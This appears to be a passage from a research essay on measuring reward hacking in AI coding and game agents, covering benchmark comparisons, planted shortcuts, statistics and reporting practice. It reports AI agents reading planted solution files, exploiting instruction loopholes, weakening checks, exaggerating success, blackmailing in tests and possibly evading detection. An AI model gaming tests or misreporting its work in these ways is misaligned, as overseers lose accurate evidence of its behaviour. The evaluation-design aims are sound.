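The 14 percent of the variation that lies between models is not evidence of a general tendency to hack, because chance alone would produce about as much. Each model's average comes from only four numbers, so the averages would differ even if a model's use of one kind of shortcut were unrelated to its use of the others. Without a general tendency, differences between models would make up, on average, a quarter of the variation that remains after removing differences between kinds of shortcut (11 of 44 degrees of freedom), or 15 percent of the total. The average correlation between two kinds of shortcut, across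 models, is about −0.1. Roth and colleagues also conclude that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its hacking in another.

Twelve models and four kinds of shortcut are too few to rule out a modest general tendency. Seven of the models never inserted text, so the text-insertion column can't distinguish between them. A weak model may also trigger a bug by mistake, which would make the bug column a poor measure of willingness to cheat.

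### Why there is no single share

The shares depend heavily on which models and shortcuts are included. Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in three data-analysis tasks, and their counts for seven agents allow the same calculation. The table below compares the two benchmarks and shows how the shares change when one column is removed from the first or one agent from the second.

| Data | Between models | Between situations | Interaction and chance |
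|---|---|---|---|
| TextArena, all shortcuts | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| TextArena without the bugs | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| BAITBENCH, all agents | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| BAITBENCH without Kimi K2.5 | 7% | 92% | 2% |

Nearly every model exploited the bugs fairly often, so including them makes the kind of shortcut look important. Without them, the models' share almost triples, though it is still not significantly more than chance would produce. Removing Kimi K2.5 from BAITBENCH lowers the models' share, because Kimi hacked far less than the other agents. Its low rate may not reflect honesty, since it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. The models' share, like heritability, applies to the population and surroundings in which it was measured.

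The model can account for a small share of the variation even when agents rank consistently across tasks. The six agents other than Kimi differed little overall, but they differed in much the same way on each task. With all seven agents included, the average correlation between BAITBENCH tasks is about 0.75, so a tendency to hack carried over from one of these tasks to another. The three tasks had the same format and nearly the same instructions, whereas the TextArena shortcuts require quite different actions.

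That tendency did not extend from one benchmark to the other. Kimi K2.5 hacked twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on TextArena, but less than a third as often on BAITBENCH.

### Traits that follow a model across tasks

Models do have some lasting traits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for them in public records of agents at work. After filtering and sampling, they had 27,803 runs by 80 models. They measured 318 features, such as how often an agent stated a plan, how often it returned to analysis after acting, and what kinds of words it used. They subtracted the estimated effects of the task and the agent software, then applied three tests.

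A feature passed the first test if two random halves of a model's runs on the same task gave results with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7. It passed the second if differences between models on one task correlated with the differences on other tasks by at least 0.3 on average, and the third if at least a tenth of the remaining variance lay between models. The first test left 179 features, the second 118 and the third 79.

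The 61 features that passed the first test but failed the second were, in Doris's terms, stable but not consistent. Even the features that passed both tests may predict only modestly, since 0.3 is the top of the range that Mischel called the personality coefficient.

Zhao and colleagues grouped the 79 features into six factors. One is planfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 said what they would do next at almost every step, while GPT-5.1 and o3 did this much less often. Four of the six factors describe writing style, and none of the features measures hacking. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire correlated only weakly with the factors (average absolute correlation 0.11), so asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for observing its work.

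Some differences in hack rates that seem to come from the models might come from the agent software instead. Prasad and colleagues tested this by moving two models from their developers' own software to a shared program, OpenCode. GPT-5.4's hack rate rose by 4.7 percentage points (95 percent interval −3.8 to 13.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2 (−11.4 to 3.3). Neither change was statistically significant. An effect of ten points remains possible, but the software probably does not explain the large gaps between agents.

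A model may also behave consistently because it applies one simple rule. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. The 21 conditions varied in who would benefit, what the payoff was and how realistic the setting was. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated only one condition, an investment decision for a pension fund, differently from a bare gamble with similar numbers. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 realistic scenarios, most strongly when its own autonomy, influence or resources were at stake.

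Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newer models are consistent because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. Older models could usually do the same calculation but more often let the story override the result. Among sampled replies that followed expected value, the share in which the model ignored the story altogether rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

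The rule does not cover every case. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but applied a discount of about 8 percent when it was worth $10 million. Tests with only small gambles would have missed this. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether a model's attitude to risk predicts reward hacking.

### Preferences and strategies that change with the task

The kind of text a model is writing can change the preferences it expresses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no such task. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices between countries in 37 percent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 percent and changing the randomness of the output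 did so in 5 percent. A test that varies only the wording can therefore make a preference look more general than it is.

The models' broad order of preferences stayed similar across writing tasks. When they ranked 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

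In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write essays, posts and other texts on 100 topics, and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. No ranking of the models by emotion or trait stayed the same across all five kinds of text. But the average agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58 between any two of the five rankings. That is high by the standards of human personality research. The differences between models were also tiny, so small changes could reorder them.

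Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, studied consistency within individual agents. They trained a program on about 9,200 attempts at software problems to predict success from 12 features, including the number of steps and the frequency of errors. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction for each attempt. Finally, they scored how similar these contributions were across an agent's attempts, with 1 meaning the same pattern every time.

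| Agent | Repeated attempts at one task | Attempts at different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Llama 405B | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Llama 70B | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The Llama agents worked in fairly similar ways when they repeated a task, but their behavior on different tasks had little in common. These are older models, and all the Llama agents used the same software, so the gap between them and the Claude agents may not come from the models. The Claude agents also no longer stood out when Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly. On that measure, all the agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks.

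Neither measure shows whether an agent is honest. An agent that copied the answer in every task could score close to 1.

### Brittle and coherent misbehaviour

Some kinds of misbehaviour may be more general than others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave and then trained them to respond consistently, for example by giving the same answer whether or not the prompt contained a misleading cue. Such training might remove a fault that appears in only some versions of a prompt, but reinforce one that appears in nearly all of them.

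Reward hacking usually declined, but sycophancy usually increased. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a math problem. One method trained a model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue matched its activity on the same prompt without the cue. This reduced hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. It reduced sycophancy in only two of 20, and the average sycophancy rate rose by 19 percentage points.

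Africa and Mani infer that reward hacking is a brittle collection of many separate tricks, while sycophancy is a coherent strategy that works almost anywhere. They also compared the training answers that a small and a large model produced for the same prompts, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a template of approval and praise, while the hacks varied widely.

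This would help explain why the TextArena shortcuts have so little in common, but the evidence is indirect. Training a model on its own ordinary answers, with no attempt to make it consistent, also tended to reduce hacking. Differences between two models' answers do not measure how much one model varies between situations. The researchers had also deliberately induced every fault. In a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased hacking.

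### What averaging over situations can recover

A weak correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another does not rule out a real general tendency. Zhao and colleagues took their second test from Seymour Epstein, who argued in 1979 that psychologists had underestimated the consistency of behaviour by comparing single acts. Many passing influences affect a single act, but they partly cancel out in an average over many situations, while the person's general tendency remains.

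The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. If behaviour in two single situations has a correlation of r, then averages over k situations have a reliability of

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Reliability (R) is the expected correlation between an average over k situations and an average over k other situations of the same kind. If the correlation between two single situations is r = 0.2, then averaging over k = 20 situations gives R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. The average predicts what happens in a single new situation much less well, with a correlation of √(rR), which is 0.41 in this example and can never exceed √r.

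| Situations in the average | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

An average over 20 situations can therefore rank models quite reliably and still account for only about 17 percent of the variance in the next situation (0.41 squared). Epstein and Mischel could both be right, since people may differ in general honesty even if nobody can predict well whether a particular child will cheat on a particular test. A company choosing between two models for thousands of varied tasks can use the average, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will tamper with one particular grading script.

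Repeating one situation helps much less than using different ones, because it averages out chance but leaves the interaction. Suppose the variances are 2 for actors, 3 for interaction and 5 for chance, so that r is again 0.2. The expected correlation between averages of 20 runs in one situation and 20 in another would be 2 / (2 + 3 + 5/20), or 0.38, compared with 0.83 for averages of single runs in 20 different situations.

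The formula assumes that the situations tested are a random sample of those that matter. Twenty versions of a coding task may give a very reliable average that measures only a tendency to cheat at coding. And if the true correlation between the TextArena shortcuts is zero, there is no general tendency to measure, so averaging over more equally unrelated shortcuts will not help predict behavior on a new one.

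### Fixed parameters and what remains of the distinction

After training, a model's response to a given text depends on its parameters, the settings used to run it, and chance. A strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of coding problems, but only because GPT-5's parameters make it respond that way. The same prompt had less effect on o3. One could therefore say that every situational effect is also a disposition, and that "cheats unless told to stop and explain" is as lasting a property of GPT-5 as its average hack rate.

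Every hack rate depends on the model and the prompt together, and something similar is true of people. A heroin user's reaction to the place where he used to inject is a lasting property of his, even though it appears only there. But situational and dispositional drivers explain differences in behavior, and researchers can still separate the two by comparing one model's hack rates across prompts, then comparing different models on the same prompt.

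Persistence tells us less about a model's tendencies than about a person's. In people, it helps to distinguish a trait from a passing mood. Because its parameters are fixed, a released model keeps every tendency until its developers retrain or replace it, even a tendency that appears only when a user asks for an unusual answer format. It is more useful to ask how many kinds of situation a tendency affects. Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances", which would also fit the hack rates on TextArena. The differences between agents on BAITBENCH are somewhat broader, since they extend across three tasks.

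Whether an effect counts as situational also depends on which models are compared. All five models in one TextArena experiment hacked less when the prompt forbade it, so most of that change is attributed to the situation. If the comparison included a model that ignored the ban, the same obedience in the other five would count as a difference between models.

Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as its surroundings. A company that always uses a model with the same hidden instructions may reasonably treat them as part of the agent, while another may treat them as a setting it can change. Notes that an agent saves between sessions raise the same problem. Like a person's memory, they can make past behaviour affect what the agent does next, but deleting them removes that effect without changing the model's parameters.

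## Designing an evaluation that separates the situation from the model

Suppose a company wants to know how often a coding agent would cheat on its software projects, and whether a different model or set-up would reduce the cheating. It has already decided what counts as part of the model and what as its surroundings. It now needs several models, many situations and a reliable way to tell when an agent has taken a shortcut.

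### Defining and detecting the shortcut

The tester should define the shortcut before the runs begin, because it is easy to stretch a loose definition to cover whatever the agents do. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise a test in which language models played chess against a strong program. The model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, which is clearly cheating. But the researchers who ran the test also counted unexpected moves as hacks, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may simply have been bad ones.

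Evaluations rely less on judgement when software can check whether an agent took a shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method of planting shortcuts, previously used in text games, to Terminal Bench, a set of 89 realistic coding and command-line tasks. They gave each agent's workspace an "admin" folder that contained the reference solution and the tests that would grade the work. A monitor flagged every read or write of those files.

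The flags are reliable, but their meaning depends on what the agent knew. The researchers say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Under the rule, this run counts as a hack. Reading the files is much better evidence of cheating in runs where the prompt prohibited it.

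The rule also misses every shortcut the tester did not plant, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The tester can catch some of the other shortcuts by hiding some of the tests and looking for programs that pass the visible ones but fail the hidden ones. Khalifa and colleagues warn that such a failure does not prove cheating, since a program written without cheating can have a bug that only the hidden tests expose. They counted only the cases that a monitor with access to both sets of tests confirmed as cheating.

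Which model appears to cheat more can depend on whether cheating is measured as a share of all runs or only of successful ones. Suppose model A passes the visible tests in 20 of 100 runs, 10 of them by cheating, and model B passes in 80 of 100, 20 of them by cheating. B has the higher rate across all runs (20 percent against 10), but A has the higher rate among successful runs (50 percent against 25). Khalifa and colleagues divide by successful runs, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look honest. Their measure leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which are also evidence of a tendency to cheat. The company needs both figures, but the share of all runs is closer to what its staff would encounter.

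### Finding the shortcut and taking it

An agent has to find a shortcut before it can take it:

hack rate = share of runs that find the shortcut × share of those runs that take it

Suppose one model finds the answer file in 90 percent of runs and uses it in 20 percent of those, while another finds it in 20 percent of runs and uses it in 90 percent of those. Both have a hack rate of 18 percent. If the company then puts the file where every agent will find it, and each model remains as likely to use it once found, the rates become 20 and 90 percent.

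A tester can separate the steps by logging when the agent lists the folder, when it opens the file and when its work depends on the contents. Dependence is easiest to detect if the planted answer contains a harmless oddity that an honest solution would not reproduce. Opening the file without using it may just be exploration. Taking a shortcut also does not always help. In the text games, Roth and colleagues found that reading a planted solution reliably helped agents win, but exploiting a planted bug helped only in some games.

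An evaluation should record refusals as well as hacks. In one of their transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the planted bug while playing Wordle and decided that using it would break the rules, but then went on looking for where the program stored the secret word. Counting only hacks would miss this refusal, though the refusal by itself would make the agent look more scrupulous than it was.

Agents that find a well-hidden file may have been looking for a way to cheat, much as a veteran who tracked down heroin in a small town probably wanted it badly. Comparing only the runs in which agents found the file therefore can't separate their willingness to use it from the effect of selecting agents that may have been searching for a shortcut. Adding runs in which every agent learns the file's location in a neutral way, such as from a list of the project's contents, removes this selection effect.

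### Varying the features independently

If the hardest tasks also have the most visible answer files, no analysis can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of visibility. The tester should therefore use the same underlying tasks throughout and separately vary their difficulty, the instructions, and how easy the answer files are to find. Three levels of each give 27 combinations, which is manageable. The 12 features in the UK AI Security Institute's study have more than seven million combinations, and Järviniemi and colleagues ran a random sample of them.

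A small change in wording can alter two features at once. Roth and colleagues ran five agents on the Terminal Bench tasks with no added instruction and with each of four increasingly specific instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent read or wrote a planted file. Each percentage is based on 85 to 89 runs.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
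|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 44.9 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9 | 25.0 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 59.8 |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 52.3 |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.3 |

The third row shows a large interaction. A warning about an information leak nearly eliminated hacking in four agents but had little or no effect on Gemini. The rise in Gemini's rate under the first warning could be chance. The rise between the last two rows could also be chance, or it could come from the wording, because an instruction not to read the admin folder reveals that the folder exists. A tester could separate the effect of the prohibition from that of the information by adding a version of the prompt that mentions the folder without forbidding anything.

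GLM-5.2 found a loophole in the most specific instruction. It had already run the scripts in the folder, and reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic because a developer who knew exactly where the leak was would close it.

They also found more hacking on harder tasks, judging difficulty by how long agents took to solve each task honestly. This is weaker evidence than the Wordle experiment, because the hard Terminal Bench tasks also differ from the easy ones in subject and length.

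### Sessions and training prompts

Some runs should start with an empty context, and others should continue from an earlier task. As in the test proposed for the Wordle games, the agent in some continued runs should only have learned where a shortcut is, while in others it should also have used it. Thaman tests agents on single tasks and on chains of tasks, using chain length as a stand-in for longer work.

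The log should also record when the first hack happens. In the Terminal Bench runs with the vaguest warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so most were not a last resort after a long struggle. However, agents also tend to look through files early for innocent reasons.

Some prompts should resemble the ones used in training, because a learned tendency may appear only in response to cues that were present then. Others should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An outside tester often does not know what the training prompts looked like and will need examples from the developer.

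### Fitting a model to the results

The additive sum used for the children's cheating tests can give impossible hack rates, such as 110 percent. A logistic model avoids this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds:

ln[p(m, s) / (1 − p(m, s))] = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s)

Here p(m, s) is the probability that model *m* takes the shortcut in situation *s*, μ is the baseline, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the situation, and γ is the effect of their particular combination. Suppose μ is −2, a hack rate of 12 percent. A model with α = 1 would hack 27 percent of the time in an average situation. In a situation with β = 1.5, the log-odds without γ would be 0.5, a hack rate of 62 percent. If the model hacks 88 percent of the time there, the log-odds are 2, so γ is 1.5.

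The tester can then split both β and γ into parts for difficulty, instructions, findability and other features of the task. Otherwise, opposite reactions can cancel out. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant material to a scenario increased misconduct in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's. A single effect shared by all the models would have hidden both changes.

Combinations with no hacks are a problem because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Bayesian models keep the estimates finite by starting from a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each feature's effect a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the data are thin, the estimates mostly reflect the prior, so the researchers left six of their 23 language models out of the comparison between strategic and other features.

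Järviniemi and colleagues ran a sample of their prompts 30 times each to estimate how much of the variation in results any statistical model could predict. Averaged over the cases they checked, a logistic model that included extra details of each scenario captured roughly half of that predictable variation. The rest presumably depends on combinations of features that the logistic model leaves out.

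A logistic curve also assumes that more of a tendency always pushes the result in the same direction. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a two-sided curve, on which a model succeeds most often when its tendency lies within an "ideal band". This would suit a trait such as initiative, because an agent that never opens an unfamiliar file will fail many tasks, while one that opens every file will read the answer key. The logistic curve is adequate for cheating itself, where less is always better.

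### How many situations and how many runs

Runs in the same situation tend to have similar results, so they carry less information than the same number of runs in different situations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes. If runs within a group always agree, the whole group counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, every run counts in full. Between the extremes, survey statisticians use Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing:

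design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

effective number of runs = total runs / design effect

Here n is the number of runs in each situation and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same situation. Suppose the company can afford 300 runs of one agent and ρ is 0.4. With 30 runs in each of 10 situations, the design effect is 1 + 0.4 × 29 = 12.6, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 24 independent runs.

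If the agent never hacks, its true rate could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no hacks in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. This gives a rough 95 percent upper bound:

| Design | Design effect | Effective runs | Upper bound if no hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 situations, 30 runs each | 12.6 | 24 | 12.6% |
| 100 situations, 3 runs each | 1.8 | 167 | 1.8% |
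| 300 situations, 1 run each | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |

More runs in the same 10 situations would barely help, because the effective number could never exceed 10/0.4, or 25. Single runs in 300 situations give the lowest bound, but the company would still need a few repetitions to tell an interaction from chance.

When no run contains a hack, the results give no information about ρ, so the tester must take it from other models or earlier tests. The bound also depends on how hack rates vary between situations, which ρ does not fully describe. With 10 situations and a ρ of 0.4, an exact calculation gives a bound of about 5.8 percent if the rates follow a smooth (beta) distribution, but 12.3 percent if the agent hacks nearly half the time in some situations and never in the others. With 100 situations, both assumptions give about 1.5 percent, so spreading the runs over more situations also makes the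 result less dependent on assumptions nobody can check.

No calculation can correct for an unrepresentative choice of situations. The 89 Terminal Bench tasks are varied, but all contain the same folder with the same name. They may count as 89 situations when studying which tasks lead to hacking, but as close to one when studying which shortcuts an agent will take.

Ordinary methods also underestimate error when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups, and warns that with only 11 to 20 models, a test designed for a 5 percent false positive rate will have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against standard confidence intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it describes a Bayesian alternative in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the model's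 overall rate.

The company would need about 200 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between hack rates of 10 and 20 percent. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces that number, because differences between tasks largely cancel out. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that does such calculations and adjusts the results for the number of comparisons, including those a researcher might leave out. Without that adjustment, 20 comparisons of identical agents would produce one "significant" difference on average.

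### Circular analysis

Misconduct is often rare, so testers rewrite a scenario until the model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in the first versions of their scenarios, and for some they rewrote large parts or tried around a dozen changes. Rewriting is a reasonable way to find out whether a safeguard can fail, but it can ruin a later experiment on what causes the misconduct.

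They call the mistake *circular analysis*. For example, a researcher writes a scenario in which a company threatens to replace an AI, and the AI behaves well. The researcher keeps revising the scenario until the AI misbehaves, then removes the threat. The AI misbehaves less often, and the researcher concludes that it was trying to preserve itself.

Part of that fall can be due to chance. Suppose the researcher tries 20 versions of the scenario, each with a true misconduct rate of 5 percent, and runs each one 20 times. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15 percent or more. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate can be expected to fall to 5 percent even if the threat had no effect.

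Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would expose this error. It would not show whether the revisions had fitted all the other details to the version with the threat, in which case removing almost any prominent element would reduce misconduct. A useful control is to remove a different element of similar length and prominence and see whether the rate of misconduct falls as much.

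Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions while revising their scenarios. They tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 features, rather than only on the combination most likely to cause misconduct, and they registered their main analyses in advance. The precautions were incomplete because the random draws favoured conditions expected to produce misconduct. Three quarters of the samples included a conflict over goals, for instance, so the revisions were fitted more closely to scenarios with a conflict than to those without one. The researchers consider this a minor limitation for comparing the features' effects. They are less sure that the results apply to natural settings, since the scenarios were still designed to elicit misconduct.

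The precautions respond to criticism from the same institute. Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

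Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers were repeating these mistakes. Many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses or control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described the results in language that assumed intentions. A scenario may also pressure a model and rule out every way of reaching its goal except bad behavior, as in a well-known test in which models blackmailed an employee. When a model wavers over contradictory instructions about shutting down, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving it equally contradictory instructions about something innocuous, such as which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

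The criticism is strongest against claims about how common or deliberate misconduct is, and weaker against a demonstration that a particular safeguard can fail. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but argue that only repetition can distinguish a tendency from an accident, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats.

### Why known incidents are a biased sample

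Real incidents have the advantage that nobody designed them to elicit misconduct, but the company can study only those that someone notices, and people notice the most harmful and conspicuous ones. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026 before OpenAI found out, and that it found out only because the system crashed.

Failed attempts are also easy to miss. In one review of test runs, Anthropic found two in which Claude Opus 4.6 recovered a benchmark's answer key and 16 in which it tried and failed. A list of successful incidents would have left out 16 of the 18 attempts. Known incidents over-represent severe cases, as samples of addiction patients do, and nobody has counted the uneventful sessions.

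Reviewing a random sample of sessions shows how often agents take shortcuts, which a list of incidents cannot do because it leaves out the total number of sessions. Rogero describes a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts were severe cases, though that rate applies only to the users and agents in that collection. Incidents are still the best source of ideas for shortcuts to plant in an evaluation.

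Published research has a similar bias. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over AI. They suspect that their selection over-represents striking positive findings because null results attract less attention.

### Average rates and worst cases

An average hack rate says little about rare situations in which an agent almost always cheats. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of meeting at least one such situation:

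P(at least one above τ) = 1 − P(risk in one situation ≤ τ)ⁿ

Here τ is a chosen level of risk and n is the number of situations the agent will meet. Suppose that in one situation in 1,000, the agent is more likely than not to cheat. A test with 100 randomly chosen situations has a 10 percent chance of including one of these. Over 10,000 situations in actual use, the agent is almost certain to meet one.

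A small test can forecast rare behavior, but only imprecisely. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries will be, for requests that could lead to misuse. Its preferred method had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a simpler one, so typical predictions were still off by a factor of several. For 10,000 queries, the error fell from 2.15 with a sample of 100 to 1.29 with 1,000. Such forecasts also assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which fails if users bring a new kind of task.

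The alternative is to search for the worst case by adjusting prompts until the agent cheats. Finding such a prompt proves that the agent can cheat and gives the developers something to fix, but it does not measure how often the agent cheats. Failure to find one may mean only that the search was too short. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult.

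The company should therefore run both kinds of test and keep the results separate, using random situations to estimate the average rate of misconduct and the search to find examples of it. A report on the search should state how many prompts the testers tried, because one success in five attempts and one in 50,000 call for different responses. To estimate what caused the misconduct, the testers need situations that played no part in the search.

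### Controlled tasks and realistic ones

Wordle with a planted file makes it easy to change one feature at a time, but it is unlike most of the work companies use agents for. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they reviewed had high external validity, meaning good evidence that the results would carry over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically enough.

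Realistic tasks contain shortcuts that nobody planned. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. In 63 percent of the successful runs, according to the model that did the audit, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A monitor that checked only for the use of planted files would have missed all of these retrievals.

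The same model can also cheat often on one test and rarely on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models behind their agents on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, whose impossible tasks can be passed only by cheating, all four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of those tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of coding agents, none cheated on more than 2 percent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that the more a model's behaviour depends on context, the less a controlled test can predict what it will do elsewhere.

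Controlled tasks are better for estimating effects, such as how much a stricter instruction reduces hacking, while samples of the company's own projects are better for estimating the overall rate of hacking. If the instruction reduces hacking in both the controlled tasks and a smaller trial on real projects, the company has good reason to adopt it.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that how a behavior's rate changes across scenarios is more informative than the rate itself. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have little tendency to preserve itself, or may avoid interfering with any procedure that people have set up. Comparing scenarios in which interference would and would not save the model helps distinguish these explanations. This is a good argument for research on causes, but someone deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how often it cheats.

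### What to report

A report should give the rate in each situation, the number of runs behind it, the uncertainty and the settings to which the result applies. A report on the published Terminal Bench counts could state that GPT-5.6 Sol read or wrote planted files in 14 of 88 tasks (16 percent, 95 percent interval about 10 to 25 percent) after a general warning, and in none of 88 (upper bound about 3 percent) when the prompt named the folder. It should add that these were command-line tasks with one kind of planted folder, and that the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

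A single overall rate can hide large differences between scenarios. In the UK institute's study, Claude Opus 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 6 percent of 8,307 samples. All of these cases came from two of the 11 scenarios, where the rates were 6 and 14 percent. The model never took the action in the 2,794 samples from the other nine. The overall rate therefore depends on how the researchers divided the samples among scenarios. They published the counts for every model and scenario, along with their code and transcripts, so readers can check this.

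Reports should also explain how they treat cheating when they measure ability. METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes people. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40) when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when runs with cheating were discarded, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR published all three estimates and concluded that none was a robust measurement. It also noted that its prompts and the wording of the tasks could affect how often the model cheated.

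Developers' own reports in 2026 were less uniform. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives hack rates for two kinds of impossible task, with and without an instruction against hacking. This is a small version of the table a reader needs. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an automated audit showed a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour, but that summary alone doesn't identify the situations responsible. In the same report, Anthropic classified a test of political influence campaigns as inconclusive because it appeared too easy for the model and used simulated people. Other developers could usefully state when a test cannot support a conclusion, as Anthropic did here. Anthropic has also said it will regularly publish findings about model behaviour beyond those in its release reports.

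Readers also need to know who controlled the information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the publication, and advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

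A low hack rate is convincing only with evidence that the test could have detected a higher one. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and said that much less visible misconduct in future models could increase its concern, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. One check is to run the same test on a model deliberately trained to cheat. If the test finds little cheating there either, a low rate for the agent being evaluated is very weak evidence that the agent rarely cheats.
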